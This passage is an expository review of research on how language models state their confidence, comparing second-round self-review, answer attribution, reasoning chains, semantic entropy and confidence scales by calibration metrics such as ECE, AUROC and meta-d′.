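A model may judge an answer better if it can also see the reasoning behind it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model answered questions from GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. A new session of the same model then received the reasoning and rated the answer from 0 to 100, but could not change it.

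The team wrote three versions of the request. The neutral one asks the model to think about the reasoning and give its confidence in the answer. A more critical one asks it to identify the flaws in the reasoning first. The third also asks for flaws but omits the model's first-round confidence.

On average across models and question sets, the neutral request raised ECE slightly and both critical requests lowered it. The improvement was greatest on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude, initially the best calibrated, became more overconfident. The share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

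The paper prints some of the reviews in full. The answers rated in this table were all wrong:

| Question and model | First round | Neutral | Find flaws | Find flaws, confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, o3-mini | 95 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
| Chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Chemistry, Claude | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Date of an announcement, Claude | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

In the chemistry question, all three models ruled out the right option because they expected part of the compound's name to stay the same after the reaction. When they reviewed the reasoning, they accepted this argument again. DeepSeek-R1 found an error in an earlier step, but decided it didn't affect the result and gave the answer 90% confidence.

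The last column may overstate the effect of hiding the confidence. In the first round, the models wrote the answer and the confidence together inside one pair of brackets. In its review of the announcement date, which ended at 10%, Claude complained that the final answer was missing. At least in this example, removing the confidence seems to have removed the answer too, and an incomplete reply naturally gets a lower rating.

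These results help explain why DeepSeek-R1 did poorly in Zeng and colleagues' test. The second message in that test is neutral, and the neutral request in Mei and colleagues' study also raised average ECE on SimpleQA. Asking for flaws seems to matter more than adding a round.

A model told to look for flaws may lower its confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where all the models got fewer than 40% of the questions right, lowering confidence in every answer would reduce ECE. On easier questions it could raise ECE, and on StrategyQA the request that hid the first confidence did raise average ECE. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after the reviews.

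### Does a model trust an answer because it is its own?

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version of the conversation and as part of the user's message in the other. The researchers then asked for confidence as a percentage, as one of seven labels or through P(True).

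They repeated this for all four options of every question, so the "own" answers are ones the conversation attributes to the model, including many it would never have picked. Both versions contain exactly the same answers, which makes them directly comparable. Because every option is included, only a quarter of the answers are right, and the ECE figures are much higher than they would be for answers the models had chosen.

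| Request | ECE, model's answer | ECE, user's answer | Extra confidence in model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.158 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.181 |
| Labels | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.268 |

With every kind of request, the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. When asked for a percentage, Qwen3 30B was 35 percentage points more confident, but Llama 3.1 70B was less than 2 points more confident. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, was 11 points more confident.

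The result is surprising because language models tend to agree with their users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat the fact that they gave an answer as evidence for it. But one version of the question asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so part of the effect may come from the word "your".

The team recommends pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for confidence. This reduces overconfidence, but it may do little else. With percentages, ECE fell by 0.179 and average confidence by 0.181. The two drops would be almost equal if the models had simply lowered all their ratings, including those for right answers. The ratings were also still far from consistent. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%, but the average total was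 between 135% and 243% for the user's answers, depending on the kind of request, and between 198% and 315% for the models' own answers.

Still, the finding fits the earlier results fairly well:

| Study | How the request refers to the answer | Room to reason about it | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, basic two-round prompt | "your guess" | no | worse for GPT-3.5 |
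| Xiong and colleagues | "the above answer" | yes | better for GPT-4 |
| Zeng and colleagues | "the solution" | yes | better for instruct models |
| Mei and colleagues | the first model's answer | yes | better for two of three models when asked for flaws |

Only one of these second rounds clearly hurt an instruct model's calibration. Its prompt described the answer as the model's own and left no room for reasoning, so either difference could be responsible. Claude is a clear exception to the pattern, since it became more overconfident even though the prompt described the answer as another model's work.

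### When a second round is worth its cost

Unlike switching from percentages to decimals, asking for confidence in a second round requires another call to the model, which has to read the question and the solution again. If it reasons for as long as it did the first time, both the amount of text it writes and the wait double. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer would then write thousands more.

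Asking in a second round takes more compute, but it can improve calibration for instruct models on hard questions. In Zeng and colleagues' test, self-reflection lowered these models' ECE by 0.090 on average, compared with 0.007 for the decimal prompt.

For math problems, however, the money may be better spent on a different model. On AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same size, had an ECE of 0.240 after one round, compared with 0.289 for Qwen2.5-32B after two. It also solved far more of the problems. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-32B with self-reflection had the lower ECE, at 0.506 compared with 0.702 for the distilled model without it.

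A neutral second round is a poor default for reasoning models, since it raised ECE in 18 of 30 cells and lowered it in only 11. Asking the model to find flaws is more promising, but Claude's results show that this needs testing on each model first.

That test requires questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can also correct overconfidence by adjusting the stated confidences, without another call to the model. A second round is therefore worth running mainly when it ranks the answers better, by lowering confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. ECE doesn't measure this, and Zeng and colleagues report no AUROC for self-reflection. A user can check with a few hundred graded answers, keeping the answers fixed and comparing AUROC between the first and second confidences.

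## What reasoning before the number does

A model can also reason within a single reply, before it writes its answer and confidence. When instruct models did this in the early studies, their calibration improved mainly because they got more answers right, while their stated confidence hardly changed. On factual questions, models trained to reason at length become better calibrated even though their accuracy barely improves. The size of this improvement depends partly on the format of the confidence, and bare decimals did poorly in the main study of these models.

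### Better answers, same confidence

Xiong and colleagues compared their basic percent prompt on GPT-3.5 with a version that told the model to work through the question first. Both prompts used the same scale, so the scale can't explain the difference in results. Each cell below gives the figure without reasoning, then the figure with reasoning. The last column again assumes that the model was overconfident throughout.

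| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.28 → 0.80 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Dates | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Law | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Business ethics | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.91 |

On average, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points and ECE fell by 17, while implied confidence changed by less than one point. ECE also moved in the opposite direction from accuracy in business ethics, where accuracy fell by 6 points and ECE rose by 7.

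Reasoning didn't make GPT-3.5's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, either. AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60 on the common-sense questions, but fell from 0.65 to 0.55 on the math problems and stayed close to chance on law. With reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the math problems and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but its AUROC was at chance level because its confidence never varied.

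Yang and colleagues reran this pair of prompts on their own models, but they plot the result without drawing a conclusion from it in the text. Their setup may also have discouraged reasoning, because most of their questions came with an instruction to provide "only the option letter of the correct answer", which conflicts with a request for step-by-step analysis.

If reasoning helps instruction-tuned models mostly by correcting their answers, it should help little on questions that only require remembering a fact. Tian and colleagues' results fit this. In their two-round prompts, letting GPT-3.5 reason before answering lowered ECE by only 0.01 to 0.02 on factual questions.

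### Models trained to reason at length

Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruct models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Three of the six (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ) are from the Qwen2.5 family. The others are GLM-Z1, EXAONE-Deep and Qwen3, whose "thinking" mode can be turned on or off.

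Two of the six question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge. NonambigQA consists of search-style questions with one clear meaning. The other four sets are the math and non-math parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are difficult multiple-choice exams. The team drew 1,000 questions from each set.

All the models got the same prompt. They had to reason about the question, review that reasoning to assess their confidence, and then choose one of ten classes. Each class paired a phrase with a range of probabilities, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). According to the prompt, each class "reflects the probability that your answer is correct", but the models had to reply with the phrase alone. The paper treats each class as the midpoint of its range, so "almost certain" counts as 95%.

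The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly affects accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5 were about equally accurate (73% and 72%), but the reasoning model had an ECE of 0.042 and the instruct model 0.129. Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two confidence classes for more than 80% of the questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its replies more widely, though it rarely went below 55%. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its instruct counterpart (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy can't explain these better scores, because GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate.

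A reasoning model counted as better calibrated only if it beat the instruct model on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. By the paper's count, it failed in only three of the 36 comparisons, each time because the instruct model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues traced these exceptions to a side effect of the answer options. If an instruct model's result was among the options, it usually said 95%. If it wasn't, the model picked the closest option and said 85%. These two levels ranked the answers fairly well, even though both were too high.

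The full tables contain a fourth exception, on the math part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105 and Qwen2.5 had 0.094. The paper also prints identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode on every question set. This is probably a copying error, and it leaves six of the comparisons in doubt, but the overall pattern holds without those six.

### Which parts of the reasoning matter

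To see when calibration improved, the team cut off each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately. On the factual questions, the reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the chain went on. The instruct models mostly showed no clear trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

The team then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. In one version, they removed the part where the model assessed its confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 deleted or rephrased expressions of doubt such as "maybe" and "I think". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed alternatives, revisions and backtracking, leaving a direct argument for the final answer.

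| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or revisions | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

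Reasoning about confidence added little. Removing it raised ECE slightly on one set, lowered it slightly on the other, and reduced AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03. Adding "think carefully about how confident you are" to a prompt seems to help much less than getting the model to think about the question.

Removing alternatives and revisions did the most harm. A model that saw only the straight argument had about the same ECE as one that hadn't reasoned at all. Removing expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident but improved its AUROC, because on TriviaQA it gave almost all its answers one of two confidence levels, 95% for answers that were mostly right and 65% for answers that were mostly wrong. Expressions of doubt may therefore affect how confident the model is overall, while the alternatives help it work out which answers to doubt.

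Removing everything that counts against an argument's conclusion would make any reader more confident in it. The experiment therefore shows that stated confidence depends on the text in the model's context, but not that exploring alternatives improved an internal estimate.

A second experiment helps with this because the models wrote the reasoning themselves. The team gave three instruct models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason in the same style. ECE fell for all three on both factual sets. GLM-4's fell most, from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. The starting figures come from a two-round prompt, which worked badly for GLM-4, but its ECE with the reasoning examples was also lower than with the one-round prompt (0.084 and 0.246).

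More reasoning of the same kind doesn't always help calibration. When researchers appended "Wait," to the end of a reasoning model's chain of thought to make it continue, calibration did not reliably improve.

### Labeled ranges against bare decimals

Yoon and colleagues also tested two other formats on the two factual sets. One kept the phrases but removed the probability ranges, and the other asked directly for a number such as 0.95. The table gives the ECE for each format. It leaves out Qwen3's thinking mode because that mode's figures for the labeled ranges are doubtful.

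| Model | TriviaQA: ranges | Phrases only | Decimal | NonambigQA: ranges | Phrases only | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (instruct) | 0.129 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.259 | 0.374 |
| GLM-4 (instruct) | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.217 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (instruct) | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.163 | 0.302 | 0.295 | 0.357 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.207 | 0.169 | 0.238 | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.379 |
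| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.380 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.306 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.330 |

Bare decimals raised ECE compared with the labeled ranges in 12 of the 14 cases, and raised the Brier score in all 14. The average increase in ECE was about 0.03 for the instruct models and 0.09 for the reasoning models. When the team resampled questions for two of the models, ECE varied with a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.021, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The increases for R1-Distill-Qwen, 0.142 and 0.185, are far too large to be chance.

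Part of the increase comes from the scoring. A model that always gives the highest confidence is scored at 0.95 with the labeled ranges but can write 1.0 as a decimal, which adds up to 0.05 to its overconfidence. That could account for most of the instruct models' average increase, but not for the increase in R1-Distill-Qwen, whose implied average confidence on NonambigQA rose from about 69% to 86%. Another possible reason is that the labeled ranges show the model ten options, five of them below 50%, whereas a model asked for a decimal sees no such list and defaults to its usual high numbers.

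Yet decimals ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in 10 of the 14 cases, including all six for the reasoning models, whose average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The decimals were too high but more useful for deciding which answers to check. Someone with a set of graded questions could use it to correct the overconfidence afterward, and might then prefer decimals.

The format also affects how much better calibrated reasoning models appear. When confidence was given as a decimal on NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5, and GLM-Z1 had a much higher one than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217). The format may be one reason why Zeng and colleagues, who asked for bare numbers, found distilled models worse calibrated than instruct models on factual questions.

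These results count against letting the model write any decimal between 0 and 1, but they don't show whether a percentage would have done better, because the team didn't test one. They also don't rule out a benefit from probability wording, since the labeled ranges divide a probability scale from 0 to 1 into ten steps, described as the chance of being correct. That benefit can't be large for instruct models, though, because the phrases without numbers gave them a lower ECE than the labeled ranges in all eight cases.

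*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows models their earlier answers, asks them to choose from nearly the same ten labeled ranges, and forbids any reasoning or explanation. Testing both formats on the same models, with and without reasoning, would show whether the ranges help only when a model reasons first.

### Does reasoning let a model sample its own answers?

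In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied DeepSeek R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model was regularly overconfident when it gave its answer and then its confidence straight afterward. When they forced it to write a long chain of thought before the final answer, its stated confidence became much more reliable, even on simple factual questions that normally require no reasoning.

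They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which remained reliable even when the model answered immediately. To calculate it, one samples many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If all ten samples agree, *H* is 0. If they split five, three and two, it is about 1.03. A high value means that the model could easily have given a different answer.

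Podolak and Verma argue that semantic entropy has an advantage because it uses more computation to explore the range of answers the model might give. A model that answers at once produces only one of them, but in a long chain of thought it can produce several and base its confidence on whether more than one is plausible.

The editing experiment supports this, since removing the alternatives hurt calibration most. The explanation also covers why calibration can improve on questions where reasoning doesn't raise accuracy. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that forcing a model to continue with "Wait," doesn't reliably help, unless the model has already run out of alternatives by then.

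The comparison with sampling is also loose, because separate samples are independent and the candidates within one chain are not. Once a model has written that Cleisthenes set up Athens's council of 500, it will probably judge later candidates in the light of that. If *n* observations each have a correlation of *ρ* with the others, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

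independent ones. Ten candidates with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth fewer than two. A chain can make up for this in a way that samples can't, by giving reasons for and against each candidate, but then the model is weighing evidence, and "sampling" is no longer a good description of what it does.

Another possibility is that the model already has a good estimate and reasoning helps it state that estimate. In the internal states of three open models, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction that carries information about calibration and another that corresponds to stated confidence. The two were orthogonal, meaning that moving along one leaves the other unchanged. This suggests that a model can have useful information about its accuracy that doesn't affect the number it writes. A chain of thought might help by putting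 some of that information into text that the model reads before it gives the number, but this result doesn't show whether it does.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made agreement between samples better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and question set, but it made token probabilities worse calibrated in most of them. This is probably because a finished argument almost determines the answer that follows, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities even if another attempt would have ended differently. Stated confidence also comes after the argument, so it could be too high for the same reason.

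### When reasoning makes a model too sure

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving a problem. The later rating was often better calibrated, but Claude's was worse on logic problems, where its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. On TriviaQA, confidence changed little between the two ratings.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to rate their confidence before and after reasoning. It treats the first rating as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and the second as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a kind of puzzle in 60% of its attempts. Before it starts, 0.6 is the right confidence for every attempt. Afterward, its confidence should be higher for the attempts that succeeded and lower for those that failed, so the average should stay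 at 0.6 while AUROC rises. Claude's AUROC on the logic problems fell, so it was worse at recognizing its failures after reasoning, and its confidence was also further from its true accuracy.

The length of the reasoning has no consistent effect either. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) links larger reasoning budgets to overconfidence and says that models inflate their stated confidence as they reason. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks where the model has to find as many correct solutions as it can. As these tasks became more complex, models with short chains of thought found a smaller share of the solutions but remained just as confident, while models with long chains lowered their confidence. On a logic problem, by contrast, a model can stop at the first argument that seems to work.

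## Changing only the scale

A few experiments changed the range of the confidence scale and almost nothing else in the prompt. A range of 0 to 100 gave better calibration than 0 to 1 for small models that judge other models' answers, but 0 to 1 did slightly better for GPT-4o mini on factual questions. Dai and Wang found that a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 20 beat 0 to 100 for every model they tested, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on the method used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

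### Swapping 0 to 1 for 0 to 100

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, a team at Meta studied models that read a question and two responses, reason about them and pick the better one. To find a good prompt for stated confidence, the team compared asking for "a confidence score (0-1)" with asking for "a confidence score (0-100)". Both prompts described the number as "how confident you are about your answer", and their sample replies were equivalent (0.3 and 30). The team also tried both ranges with an instruction to express any uncertainty while reasoning.

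Two of the four judges were ordinary Llama models, and the other two came from the J1 family, which is trained specially for judging. Each cell gives the calibration error for the 0 to 1 scale first and then for the 0 to 100 scale.

| Judge | Plain reasoning | Reasoning that expresses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.263 → 0.203 | 0.188 → 0.143 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.211 → 0.171 | 0.262 → 0.185 |
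| Llama 70B | 0.199 → 0.178 | 0.148 → 0.145 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.182 → 0.200 | 0.157 → 0.162 |

The error in this table is the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To calculate it, one sorts the *N* answers by confidence, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence, and measures how far apart the highest and lowest totals are:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,(z_i - c_i), \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k,$$

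where the total starts at *C*₀ = 0. The extra factor *c*ᵢ gives more weight to confident answers. If a judge writes 0.9 every time and is right 70% of the time, the total falls to about −0.9 × 0.2 = −0.18. The Kuiper statistic is then about 0.18, close to the ECE of 0.20.

The range from 0 to 100 had the lower error in six of the eight comparisons, and the average error fell from 0.201 to 0.173. The whole gain came from the two small judges, whose error fell by 0.056 on average. The average error of the two judges with 70 billion parameters didn't change.

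The second column may not isolate the effect of the range. The team prints the prompt with the extra instruction only for 0 to 100. It uses the wording "how likely your answer is to be correct" and a sample reply of 50. If the 0 to 1 version kept the original wording and sample, the two versions differed in wording and sample reply as well as range. In the first column, where the prompts otherwise match, 0 to 100 did better for three of the four judges.

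In *I-CALM*, a study of when a model should decline to answer, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a small difference in the other direction. They first checked whether the format of the model's confidence mattered. GPT-4o mini answered the 14,267 questions of PopQA, many of them about obscure facts. It could begin with "I don't know", but still had to give its best guess and its confidence in that guess.

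| Range | Share of answers wrong | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 63% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0 to 20 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 100 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0% to 100% | 62% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

With so many questions, chance would usually change ECE by less than 0.01, so the difference of 0.03 is probably real. Accuracy was no higher with the decimal format, so the improvement must have come from lower confidence. The model got only 37% or 38% of the answers right. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 75% with decimals and 79% with the other formats.

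However, the decimal prompt also told the model to use four decimal places and gave 0.8765 as an example. A model that has to write four digits can't just put 0.95 or 0.9, and an example below 0.9 may lower its answers. Either the extra digits or the example could explain the whole difference. Zong and colleagues regard the four formats as equally good and use 0 to 1 in the rest of their work. The percent sign also seems to make no difference, since 0 to 100 had the same scores with and without it.

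### The same answer under seven requests

Xia and colleagues came close to separating the effect of the range from that of the wording. They asked for confidence in a second message after the model had answered, so the request could not change the answer. Three of their seven requests asked for "the probability that your answer is correct" and differed only in range: 0.0 to 1.0, 0% to 100%, or 0 to 10. The second of these combines percent with "probability", which the study of seventeen prompts did not do. A fourth request replaced "probability" with "confidence" on the decimal scale, and a fifth used "certainty". The last two asked the model to choose among 13 phrases, such as "highly likely", which they then converted into numbers.

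The team measured how much a model's confidence in an answer varies with the confidence request, using a score called robustness, which is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidences that the same answer receives. Robustness was 0.913 across the seven requests, so the average standard deviation was 0.087. When the team instead reworded the instruction to answer the question and kept the confidence request the same, robustness was 0.986, and the average standard deviation was 0.014.

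So the way one asks for confidence clearly matters, but this doesn't show that the range does. Suppose the five requests for a number all produced 0.95 and the two requests for a phrase both produced 0.76. The standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{7}}\times(0.95-0.76) \approx 0.086,$$

almost exactly what the team measured, even though the range made no difference at all. The phrases "likely" and "very good chance" count as 0.7 and 0.8 in the team's conversion, so a gap of this size is realistic.

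The correlations between requests support this reading. Changes of range or key word left a model's scores more closely correlated than a switch to phrases did, and the scores of larger models were more stable. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble when they had to pick a phrase by its letter. (The request for "certainty" appears in the paper with a range of 0 to 10, although the description puts it at 0 to 1, so that one may have changed both the word and the range.)

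Xia and colleagues didn't calculate ECE separately for each request, so their published figures don't show whether decimals are better calibrated than percentages when both prompts ask for a probability. The replies they collected could be used to find out.

Kim and Kang also tried whole numbers from 0 to 100 instead of decimals, to check their result about the prompt used to measure token probabilities. The result held, so it does not depend on the decimal format.

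### A scale from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang focused on the number of steps in the scale. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on exam questions from MMLU, math word problems from GSM8K and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They asked for a whole number between two limits, where the lower meant "no confidence at all" and the upper meant "absolute certainty", and changed only the limits. To compare the scales, they converted each reply *c* on a scale from *l* to *u* into (*c* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), so 19 on a scale from 0 to 20 became 0.95.

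On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and three values made up most of each model's replies. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

The table gives the ECE on each scale, averaged over the three question sets.

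| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0–10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0–50 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0–100 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The scale from 0 to 20 had the lowest ECE for all six models. Each model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point across the scales, so the differences in ECE come from the confidences.

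This is odd, because the 21 values from 0 to 20 correspond exactly to the multiples of five from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five in 94% of its replies on the 0–100 scale, so it could have expressed nearly all of the same confidences on the 0–20 scale.

The model gave different values instead, and spread them more widely. On MMLU, the entropy of its replies rose from 1.48 bits to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. A likely reason is that 18 and 19 aren't round numbers, so a model expressing high confidence on the shorter scale has no single default reply like 95.

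### What meta-d′ adds

A wider spread is useful only if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Dai and Wang tested this with meta-d′, which psychologists use to measure how well people can tell when they are right. It assumes that the confidence behind each answer follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. If it is 0, the curves coincide and confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

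To estimate this distance, Dai and Wang counted every confidence above a cutoff as high. They used cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95. The formula is

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where *H* is the share of right answers with high confidence, *F* is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. A model that becomes more confident about everything raises both shares, so its meta-d′ need not change. In this respect the measure resembles AUROC.

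The average meta-d′ was 1.59 on the scale from 0 to 20 and 1.51 on the scale from 0 to 100. These averages include a seventh model, Llama 3 8B. All seven models did better on the scale from 0 to 20, but the improvement is modest. If half the wrong answers get high confidence, an increase from 1.51 to 1.59 raises the share of right answers with high confidence only from 93.4% to 94.4%. The scale from 0 to 5 gave the worst result, 1.34.

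Dai and Wang put more emphasis on the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which is meant to adjust for how well the model does the task. The average ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.82. In psychology, d′ is calculated from the answers alone, but Dai and Wang's d′ also uses the confidence scores, at a different cutoff from meta-d′. A change of scale can therefore affect both parts of the ratio, which makes it harder to interpret than meta-d′ alone.

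For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the ratio was 0.03 higher on the shorter scale at each of three temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words). The advantage was the same when the prompt told the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, and when it swapped the meanings of the scale's two endpoints. Zong and colleagues included the scale because of this study, but found the same ECE for GPT-4o mini on 0 to 20 as on 0 to 100. They used an older model and harder questions, so the advantage may hold only for certain models or tasks.

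### Favorite numbers on odd scales

On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the whole numbers in that range are. If the model had worked out its confidence and then converted it to the scale, multiples of five should not have been so common. The table shows how two of the models responded to unusual ranges. "Out of range" means that the reply fell outside the limits by more than 5% of the scale's width.

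| Range | GPT-5.2: multiples of five | Out of range | Meta-d′ | Qwen3-30B: multiples of five | Out of range | Meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94% | 0% | 1.84 | 95% | 0% | 1.22 |
| 0–97 | 89% | 0.5% | 1.79 | 93% | 1.2% | 1.18 |
| 0–73 | 77% | 1.8% | 1.71 | 83% | 5.8% | 1.05 |
| 14–86 | 72% | 2.4% | 1.68 | 80% | 6.5% | 1.02 |
| 3–38 | 58% | 8.6% | 1.45 | 68% | 21.2% | 0.78 |

The habit matters because the same number expresses different levels of confidence on different scales. A reply of 70 means 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 100, but 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 73. A model that writes 70 on both out of habit will report the wrong confidence on at least one. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 slightly reduced meta-d′ for all six models, and Dai and Wang suggest that models favor the number 100 itself.

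Raising the bottom of the scale had a similar effect. A range of 20 to 100 made no significant difference, but a range of 60 to 100 raised GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.16. The models kept writing numbers close to 100 instead of spreading their replies over the new range.

Dai and Wang also looked at the probabilities of the tokens that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B could write as their confidence. On the scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five made up 92% of the probability among the five most likely tokens for Llama and 94% for Qwen. On the scale from 0 to 20, they made up 67% and 70%. The bias toward round numbers is therefore present before the model picks a token, and picking tokens more randomly does little to remove it. At the highest temperature tested, 88% of GPT-5.2's replies on the scale from 0 to 100 were still multiples of five.

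Dai and Wang think the models favor these numbers because they are common in training data. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate how people state their confidence. The token probabilities fit the first explanation but can't establish it, since they could look the same if the second were true.

### How clustering makes ECE depend on the bins

When most replies take one of three values, a small change in the bin boundaries can move a large share of them into a different bin. Suppose a model states a confidence of 90 for 50 answers, 48 of them right, and 95 for another 50, 42 of them right. It is underconfident at 90, where 96% of its answers are right, and overconfident at 95, where 84% are right.

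With ten bins of equal width, both values can fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. The bin's accuracy is 0.90 and its average confidence is 0.925, so the ECE is 0.025. With 20 bins, the two values fall in different bins and the ECE is

$$0.5 \times |0.96 - 0.90| + 0.5 \times |0.84 - 0.95| = 0.085,$$

more than three times as high for the same replies. Even the number of bins doesn't settle the matter, because 0.90 lies exactly on the edge between two of the ten bins. A program that puts it in the lower bin also gets 0.085.

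Dai and Wang measured the effect for two models on MMLU. They used both equal-width bins and "equal-mass" bins, which each hold the same number of replies.

| Model and scale | 10 bins of equal width | 20 bins of equal width | 10 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
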